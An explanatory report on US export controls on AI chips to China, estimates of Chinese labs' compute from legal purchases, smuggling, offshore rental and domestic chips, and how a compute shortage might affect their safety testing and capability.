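# US chip export controls and the safety practices of Chinese AI labs

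## The chip controls, and what a lab needs compute for

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), along with equipment for making them. The US government worried about military uses of AI and, more broadly, about losing the American lead in it. Companies use the same chips to build chatbots and coding assistants, so Chinese AI developers, or "labs", now have less computing power than they would buy in an open market.

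It is an open question whether this chip shortage leads labs to test their models less for dangerous behaviour or to release them differently. It could plausibly reduce testing, since tests use chips and earn no revenue. But testing may need too few chips for a shortage to affect it, or law, habit and competition may determine how much Chinese labs test, regardless of their chip supply.

### Accelerators and the companies that want them

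An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. It does thousands of these calculations at once, far more than an ordinary processor, and keeps the numbers in fast memory close by. Nvidia, the American market leader, sells the H100 and H200, from its Hopper generation, and chips from the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations. Its American rival AMD sells the MI325X, and the Chinese company Huawei makes the Ascend series. Labs link hundreds or thousands of accelerators to train a large model, so the speed of the links matters as well as the speed of the chips.

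"Compute" means the computing work a lab can do. It depends on how many accelerators the lab can use, how good they are, and how long it has them. A lab can own accelerators, or it can rent them from a cloud company, including one abroad, and use them over the internet. Chinese companies' offshore compute consists of the accelerators outside China that they rent this way or own through subsidiaries.

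The main Chinese developers are these:

- DeepSeek, of Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and became famous abroad with its R1 model of January 2025.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, develops the Qwen models and rents out compute to other companies.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot.
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, develops the Hunyuan models.
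- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models.
- Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. In January 2025 the US government put it on the Entity List, its export blacklist.
- MiniMax, of Shanghai, makes language and video models.

All seven labs have released at least some models with open weights, which means anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters. A developer cannot recall such a model or stop users from training the safeguards out of it, so it has to do any planned testing before the release.

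### What uses up the compute

Experiments take a large and irregular share of a lab's compute. Researchers test new designs and mixes of training data on small models, discard most of what they try and scale up what works. The final training run produces the model the lab will release, and a big run occupies its accelerators for weeks. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. In later stages, the lab trains it on examples of good answers and rewards it for solving problems.

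Once the model is out, the lab needs compute for inference, which means running the model to answer users. This need lasts as long as the product has customers and grows with their number, so a popular model can leave the lab with fewer chips to develop the next one.

Safety work has to share compute with all these uses. Safety training, part of the later training stages, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Safety testing means running the finished or nearly finished model on tasks that could bring out dangerous behaviour, and judging the results. Testing uses chips for inference, just as serving customers does.

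These uses compete, though not always for the same chips. China's leading labs still depend heavily on Nvidia's processors for their flagship models, especially in the early, compute-heavy stages of training, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story. Inference splits into many independent jobs that each fit on one server or a few, and it runs more easily on slower or Chinese-made accelerators. Testing splits the same way, so a lab can be badly short of training chips and still have enough lesser ones to test with. Conversely, at least in principle, testers at a lab with a popular product and full servers may need the same machines as its paying users in the week of a launch.

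"Safety testing" covers two activities that have little in common except that both involve prompting a model. One is content-safety testing, which Chinese rules require to check for banned, politically sensitive or otherwise unlawful output. The tester gives the model a bank of questions, some that it should answer and some that it should refuse, and counts the failures.

Severe-risk testing checks whether a model could help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, or act beyond human control. Testers may give the model access to a mock computer network and see whether it can break in, or have biologists judge whether its advice would help someone make a pathogen. Such tasks can take a model hours of work with software tools, and one failed attempt is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because a determined user might find a better prompt. If the model has open weights, testers should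 also try a version without safeguards, since anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

A model can do well on content-safety tests and badly on severe-risk tests. For example, it may refuse every question about Tiananmen Square but give competent help with malware. The claim that a Chinese lab "tests for safety" therefore means little unless we know which kind of testing it refers to. A lab short of compute can hardly cut content-safety testing, because it is a condition of doing business with the Chinese public. If a compute shortage reduces any testing, it is more likely to reduce severe-risk testing.

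### The controls from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, released the first rule on 7 October 2022. It applied to advanced computing chips and computers that contain them, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a companion rule on chipmaking tools released a year later. Sellers could apply for a licence to export these products, but BIS reviewed applications for China under a "presumption of denial", which effectively barred the exports, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's briefing *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

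The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links between its chips and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 kept the H100's calculation speed, so for about a year the controls restricted Chinese buyers much less than the headlines suggested.

In October 2023 BIS closed that gap with an update that covered the A800 and H800 and targeted shipments routed through third countries, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). The test now depended on total processing performance (TPP) and no longer on the links between chips. The main category covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more that also have enough TPP per square millimetre, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts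 Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800.

The H100 runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same product. Advertised speeds can mislead, because Nvidia also quotes a figure twice as high that holds only for "sparse" calculations, in which half of the numbers in one of the grids are zeros in a regular pattern. A guide from the Beijing law firm AnJie Broad, *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026; roughly, "The scope and limits of BIS's restrictions on overseas cloud compute"), warns companies that sparse and peak figures from marketing material are no substitute for the technical data needed for a formal classification.

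The October 2023 controls depended on where a buyer was headquartered as well as where it operated. A seller needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, for example, could not buy the chips unless the seller had a licence. CM Trade Law (2026), the blog of the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates the requirement to 17 November 2023.

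Nvidia responded to the new thresholds with the H20, a Hopper chip for the Chinese market with a TPP of about 2,370. It was the most powerful chip that Chinese firms could legally buy until 2026. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, cites an estimate that the H20 is about six times less powerful than the H200. That ratio refers to the speed of arithmetic, and the two chips are much closer in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. The H20's bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes a second (GB/s), compared with 4,800 for the H200. Inference depends heavily on this rate, so the H20 was respectable for serving users or running tests, though poor for training.

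Policy then changed several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, which halted sales. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

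### The H200 licences

BIS turned the H200 promise into a rule on 15 January 2026. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, as the text in the Federal Register (2026) sets out. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and fits comfortably. AMD's MI325X comes to about 20,900, so the limit looks as if BIS drew it around existing products. Blackwell chips stay outside. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

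- the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which excludes designs made only for China;
- filling the order will not delay American customers or divert factory capacity from them;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what American customers have received for use at home;
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely; and
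- an independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment, by sample if it likes, before export.

The laboratory test also lets the United States collect a 25% tariff on the chips. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so sending them through an American laboratory makes them imports. Tang and Tran describe this routing as deliberate. The White House had announced the tariff on 14 January for chips in the same performance range. According to Morgan Lewis, it exempted imports for American data centres and research, among other domestic uses, so it falls mainly on chips bound for abroad.

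The conditions may not restrain anyone much. Tang and Tran point out that chips can change hands after import and that shell companies can hide who uses them, while American officials have little reach inside China. The volume cap was also generous. Some researchers they cite thought it would let in just under a million H200s.

The relaxation applied only to direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Licence applications for exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere, such as in Singapore, still faced a presumption of denial. Some in the trade doubted whether that older restriction still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of it to another section of the regulations and BIS was not enforcing the new rule. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that, according to CM Trade Law, confirmed the November 2023 licence requirement had never lapsed but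 did not require data-centre operators acting in good faith to switch off chips they already had.

### Beijing's limits on supply

A US licence allows a chip to be exported, but China also controls whether it can be imported. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, a report for the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, wrote that in July 2026, half a year after the rule, the United States had licensed more buyers but deliveries remained negligible. This is partly because the Chinese government wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Tang and Tran cite reports that regulators approved imports selectively, sometimes on condition that the buyer also took a minimum share of domestic chips under a "70:30" ratio, and that they cautioned firms against foreign chips unless strictly necessary.

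By November the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips in recent months, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Financial Express (2026), an Indian newspaper, reports all three figures, citing Reuters.

The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported US$2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be US$4,000 per chip for a product that normally sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and deliveries before that quarter were tiny. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the chips as sales, or they may have reached Hong Kong through other sellers. The figure is better treated as a press report of a large stock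 than as a count.

Even a much smaller stock in Hong Kong would complicate any argument about the effects of the US controls. Some of the chip shortage in Chinese labs during 2026 came from their own government's industrial policy. If a lab cut its testing that year because it lacked chips, the US controls would be only one of the causes.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Renting remained the obvious way around the controls. BIS had long held that giving a customer remote access to a cloud service was not in itself an "export", so a Chinese lab that could not buy a Blackwell server could train on one in Malaysia. BIS already considered some of these deals unlawful. According to the law firm Katten's briefing *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an older control applies where a company from a restricted country buys the data-centre capacity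 or accounts for more than half of its remote use. It did not cover smaller shares of a big data centre.

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim rule to close this route, and it took effect on 19 November. According to the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated 15 November, the rule was meant to bring the treatment of remote access into line with that of physical shipments.

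A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. With the H100 as the unit,

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

About 333 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200s, each with a TPP of about 36,000, are enough to reach the threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, about 2.7 times the threshold, so a lab could not rent enough chips for a run of that size under the limit. It could rent a few hundred H100s for a round of safety tests if the limit applies to each customer separately. AnJie Broad considers that point unsettled because the text could also mean that BIS adds up the chips rented by all of a data centre's restricted customers. In that case, the operator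 could need a licence to serve even a small customer.

Several provisions target foreseeable evasions. National Law Review (2026) explains that the capacity of "linked" data centres is counted together if they share resources or workloads, and that access through an intermediary counts as access. The rule also covers third-country firms that train models for Chinese companies. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips needs authorisation at that point. BIS will presume that a supplier knew of a forbidden use if it went ahead even though the data centre would not disclose its customers.

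The only exclusion by type of use is for compute used solely for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks the next video in an app. This exclusion could matter to ByteDance. It does not cover anything that generates text, images or software, and neither law firm mentions an exclusion for safety work. An hour of severe-risk testing on a rented H100 counts toward the threshold just as an hour of training does.

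BIS added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, but exempted US companies. The agency also made it harder for chip factories outside China to show that a Chinese-designed processor is not a controlled data-centre chip, which could affect the supply of China's own accelerators. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule as well.

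### After 16 November

China's commerce ministry objected the next day. It accused the United States of abusing export controls and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

That same day, 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and Nvidia did not say whether the halt was temporary. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the news as raising doubts about the whole licensing arrangement. For the moment, the legal route for H200s into China and the rental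 route around the controls were both narrowing.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The tone was warm, but the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese account of the talks promised more cooperation on AI. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thought Beijing's best course was to court Trump and hold off on new restrictions of its own. Beijing has mostly done so. Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports that on 24 November the commerce ministry extended the suspension of its export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. American chipmakers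 and arms manufacturers need these metals, so the extension ruled out the most obvious form of retaliation for two months.

The new rule immediately affected Southeast Asia, where many Chinese developers rent compute. Nvidia told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. One project in trouble was a plan by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, to lease advanced compute to ByteDance. Bankers stopped issuing about US$500 million of credit for the project, and ByteDance might drop the deal, CNA reports. An executive at another cloud provider complained that the rule came with "no guidance on execution".

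Some chips reach China despite the controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into the country, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. He said Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers it suspected of smuggling.

Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have a 90-day grace period, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. AnJie Broad stress that applying by that date is not enough. Chinese labs could still rent a good deal of advanced compute abroad before mid-November 2026, so the safety records of models released before then provide no evidence about the tighter rule's effects. The rule may still change. BIS is taking comments until 18 January, according to Legal 500's *Commerce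 Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), and the trade truce between the US and Chinese governments expires on 10 January unless they extend it.

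## How much compute Chinese labs have

Chinese labs do not publish how many accelerators they have. Researchers estimate the number from company accounts, trade data, indictments and press reports, and express it in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. An H200 counts as 1, a Blackwell B200 as about 2.3 to 2.5, and an H20 as 0.15. The measure excludes memory bandwidth, so it understates how well a country with many H20s can serve users.

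### China's share of the world's compute

The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the analyst Aqib Zakaria wrote for the China newsletter in spring 2026. He arrived at 2.8 million H100e, with 90% confidence in a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, by adding up four supplies of chips:

| Supply | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
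| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Offshore compute | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Nick Corvino approached the same question from demand in a second ChinaTalk article. He estimated that serving all of China's AI users, from chatbots to video surveillance, keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. If deployed inference chips work 55% of the time, China needs 431,000 of them. For training he started with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, added half because he suspects that labs understate such figures, and scaled up to the whole industry. That gave another 128,000 H100e and a minimum of about 558,000 in all. He then assumed that 20% of all the chips China has ever bought are working at a given moment:

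558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million.

The match between the two estimates is only limited reassurance, even though the two men compared notes only after finishing, because the 20% figure is based largely on conversations. At 30% the estimate would be 1.9 million H100e, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million. Corvino also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for work and training clusters between runs. On his figures, the compute in use averages about 271,000 H100e over a year, and dividing that by 20% gives only 1.4 million.

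A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if officials counted 16-bit operations, or half that if they counted 8-bit ones. Zakaria's figures for supplies inside China add up to 1.8 million H100e, which would be fairly close to the 16-bit figure.

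American companies have far more compute. The research group Epoch AI tracks who owns the world's leading AI chips, which totaled roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of this total, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned more than 70%, about fourteen times as much. The Chinese share excludes smuggled chips and rented offshore compute. Using Zakaria's figure of 2.8 million H100e instead lowers the ratio to about five to one, although this counts some offshore chips on both sides because American cloud companies own them.

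### One American lab and the whole of China

*A big lesson of my China visit*, an Understanding AI newsletter article by a writer who toured Chinese AI companies, mentions an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. The estimate's source is unclear, but Epoch AI's published numbers lead to nearly the same comparison.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China has 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of smuggled chips and puts this at roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. That estimate is based on the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed for its data centres, the power needs of Nvidia's chips, and assumptions about which generations OpenAI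 rents.

The comparison with OpenAI roughly holds for chips in China, but it fails once offshore compute is included, because Zakaria's total for Chinese compute is about two thirds larger than OpenAI's. However, the Chinese totals include chips used to rank videos, recognise faces or run factories, and AI labs cannot use all of those.

Estimates of individual labs' compute are mostly for American labs. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers the five largest US developers and no Chinese ones so far. Anthropic probably had at least a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and Google DeepMind between about 1 and 2.5 million. The closest figure for Chinese labs is from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. No comparable figure is public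 for DeepSeek or Moonshot.

These estimates describe the end of 2025 or the first months of 2026. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025 and OpenAI's grew about fourfold, so the ratios may already be out of date.

### Chips bought legally

Chinese companies bought an estimated 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the first export rule in October 2022. Over the next year, they bought 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, modified chips that were still legal. The H800s make up a quarter of the legally bought compute, and they were the last good training chips Nvidia could sell to China in bulk until 2026.

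Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s up to April 2025. They amount to only 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), but ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference. The chips therefore provide a fairly large capacity for serving users that the H100e total does not reflect. These sales are the best-documented part of the count because the sellers are public companies with published accounts.

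Job postings show that the labs still build around Nvidia. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, covers postings from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba. ByteDance, for instance, wanted an engineer to speed up its inference system with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Such postings show which chips a company works with, but not how many it has.

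About 600,000 of the H200s licensed in 2026 are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. If they exist, they equal 600,000 H100e, more than all the foreign chips China bought legally through 2025. Beijing could quickly increase the national total by about a fifth by letting them in.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates, one based on chips that leave the legal supply chain and the other on chips on sale in China.

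For the export side, the researchers collected indictments and press investigations alleging that about 282,000 H100e had been smuggled in total. They lowered this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that roughly a quarter of diverted compute is detected. That guess was informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each might sell. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, some with a few dozen chips and some handling thousands.

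Two cases account for nine tenths of the 282,000. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. The prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment that $510 million of it reached China, although other passages suggest that most of it did. In the other, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some or all of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China.

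Zakaria's lower figure of 452,000 builds on CNAS (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from under 20,000 to almost 800,000. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, with stocks that implied about 100,000 H100s if the sellers told the truth. Zakaria raised his own estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, in response to news of a single indictment, the Supermicro case.

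*5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on tracking chips, describes the arrest on 1 October 2026 of a Californian server dealer whom prosecutors accuse of routing more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reports that Epoch AI found trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, traced individual shipments and identified far less, with 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Investigators see only part of the trade, and its full size is unknown.

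Smugglers prefer the best chips, so smuggling matters more for training than its share of the total suggests, though Nvidia will not service the machines. The evidence that DeepSeek gets smuggled chips comes from anonymous sources. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* relays an account from six people, who said that dealers took apart Blackwell servers in Southeast Asian data centres, moved the parts through customs under false pretences and rebuilt the servers in China. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a US official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia but would not explain how the government knew. Wu and colleagues found a DeepSeek vacancy for a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, which supports the claim about the location but does not prove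 that the chips are there.

### Offshore compute

Offshore compute is the largest item in Zakaria's count and the one he is least confident in. He listed known clusters, such as one in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses through Oracle, along with Tencent and Alibaba projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. He estimated a range for each, then scaled up the result to account for unreported clusters.

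The quality is high because data centres outside China could buy Blackwells. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* cites a Wall Street Journal report on 36,000 of them in Malaysia for ByteDance's use, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. That would be about 80,000 to 90,000 H100e for one customer. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, claimed that Moonshot had bought servers with GB300s, a Blackwell model, and used others in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware.

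Distance seems unlikely to stop Chinese labs from using this pool for large-scale training. Zakaria doubts they can, since signals take time to travel between China and the data centre, but the heavy traffic in training runs between chips in the same building, and a lab needs to send its data there only once. Fortune (2025) relayed a report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of training data, planning to take the finished models home. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, as one of Zakaria's readers pointed out.

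BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access targets this channel. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. Remote access may account for a third of Chinese companies' compute. If BIS enforces the rule strictly, they could lose much of that compute, including many of their best chips.

### Chinese chips, and how Huawei links them

Huawei accounts for most of the compute from Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C, together equivalent to 700,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they add only 70,500 H100e. Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin contribute even less. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute during 2025, but only when compute is measured by the chips' rated speed.

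Wu and colleagues' best guess is that labs use domestic chips fairly often for inference and rarely to pre-train large models. Zhipu advertises that it trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on domestic chips, but that model has 16 billion parameters, probably a tenth to a hundredth as many as the labs' largest models. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded open models in May 2026 and found that Zhipu was the only notable lab to disclose training on Ascends, though others may have done so without saying. Since then, the delivery company Meituan has said it trained its LongCat-2.0 model wholly on clusters of its own AI chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report (roughly, "Traces of Nvidia Blackwell chips found in six AI models").

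The preference follows from how the two kinds of work use chips. Training a large model is a single job spread over thousands of accelerators. Each handles part of the model or data, and they must repeatedly exchange results before any can continue, so one slow link or broken chip can hold up all the others. Inference jobs do not depend on one another, so if a server fails, the others can carry on. It is also much easier for a lab to adapt the software for one finished model to a new chip than to adapt its whole training system.

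Links between chips are a particular weakness of the 910C. In its ordinary form it uses PCIe 4.0, a general-purpose standard for connecting computer parts, and Nvidia's NVLink is more than ten times faster, according to an analysis by Epoch AI. Huawei's answer is the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 of the chips through a custom network called the Unified Bus. At about 0.77 H100e per chip,

384 × 0.77 ≈ 295 H100e.

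Nvidia's standard rack of 72 Blackwells provides about 165 to 180 H100e. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them, which takes more electricity and adds more parts that can fail. To reach thousands of chips, a data centre connects many of these systems through a slower network. Engineers try to keep the parts of a model that constantly exchange data within one system, so that less data crosses the slower network.

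The Unified Bus still has less than half of NVLink's bandwidth, and common machine learning software supports it less well. A lab can train on such a machine, but it will probably get less out of each rated H100e than it would from Nvidia hardware, and need more engineering time.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in published weights

Until November 2026, claims that Chinese labs trained on Blackwells rested on statements from officials and unnamed informants. On 12 November, Unemployment Labs, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published technical evidence from the labs' models. Its report covers six open-weight models released since April 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ling-3.1-flash from the financial technology company Ant Group.

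The method depends on how a lab sets the model's parameters before training starts. A program fills them with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always yields the same numbers. The accelerator splits this work among all its processor cores to save time, and the number of cores affects which number goes into which parameter.

Nvidia's generations differ in their number of cores, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains. Hopper chips have 132, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Each core runs 2,048 threads, or parallel strands of calculation, so a large job is split as follows:

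- Hopper: 132 × 2,048 = 270,336 threads
- B200 and B300: 148 × 2,048 = 303,104 threads
- GB200 and GB300: 152 × 2,048 = 311,296 threads

Training then changes most of the numbers but leaves a few nearly unchanged. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout to find ones that reproduced those few values. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 matched the layout with 148 cores, and the other four models matched the one with 152.

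Soha reports that in testing, a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's parameters, 445 of them to the last bit, while an H100 could not reproduce them. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had already disclosed their hardware. The only alternative the researchers identified was specially configured AMD chips, which the US also restricts. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the researchers ruled these out for V4-Flash and thought them very unlikely for the other models.

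Outside verification is more limited. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he has not named, verified the results. By mid-November, the public code came with data for only five sets of weights, which did not include V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

Unless the data are wrong, someone almost certainly initialised V4-Flash on a Blackwell, and very likely did the same for the other models. This does not prove that the labs also trained the models on Blackwells, because a lab could create the starting values on one machine and train on another. But a lab would have little reason to do that, and would normally initialise a model on the cluster that was about to train it. The study supports a large role for Blackwells in training, but does not show that the labs used only Blackwells.

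The traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models do not show where the chips were or who owned them. A Blackwell rented in Malaysia leaves the same trace as one smuggled into Inner Mongolia. Mahadik notes in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that the traces also do not establish that anyone broke the law.

The researchers also estimated that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months. They priced some of the clusters at $200 million to $300 million. At about $70,000 per chip, that would mean roughly 2,900 to 4,300 chips, or up to about 11,000 H100e. This is several times what DeepSeek used for V3 and less than 1% of OpenAI's total fleet. However, a lab needs much more compute than its final training run uses, and the researchers say they are not confident in their chip counts.

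The latest models examined from Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent still showed signs of Hopper chip use. Access to the best hardware therefore seems to vary among Chinese labs, and some small labs may have had better chips for their flagship models than much larger companies did.

### How far the shortage shows in capability

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, estimated that DeepSeek V4 trails the American frontier by about eight months. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best models overall by a roughly constant lag. Meanwhile, the gap in training compute has grown, though not dramatically.

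These lags seem smaller than the compute shortage would suggest. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, tenfold growth takes about 20 months, so a lab with a tenth of OpenAI's compute would be about 20 months behind. An eight-month lag corresponds to a compute gap of only about 2.5 times. This calculation is crude, and the tenfold gap in spending is based on MiniMax and Zhipu, so it may not apply to DeepSeek. But if capability depended only on chips, Chinese models would likely be further behind.

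Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude, whereas researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion. Epoch AI guesses that the technique shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use. If so, the real lag is longer than the measured one.

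Chinese labs can also copy ideas. After OpenAI released the first model trained to reason at length, other labs released similar models within months, some using several times less compute. American labs can copy too, especially from open models, so it is hard to say how much copying helps the side with less compute.

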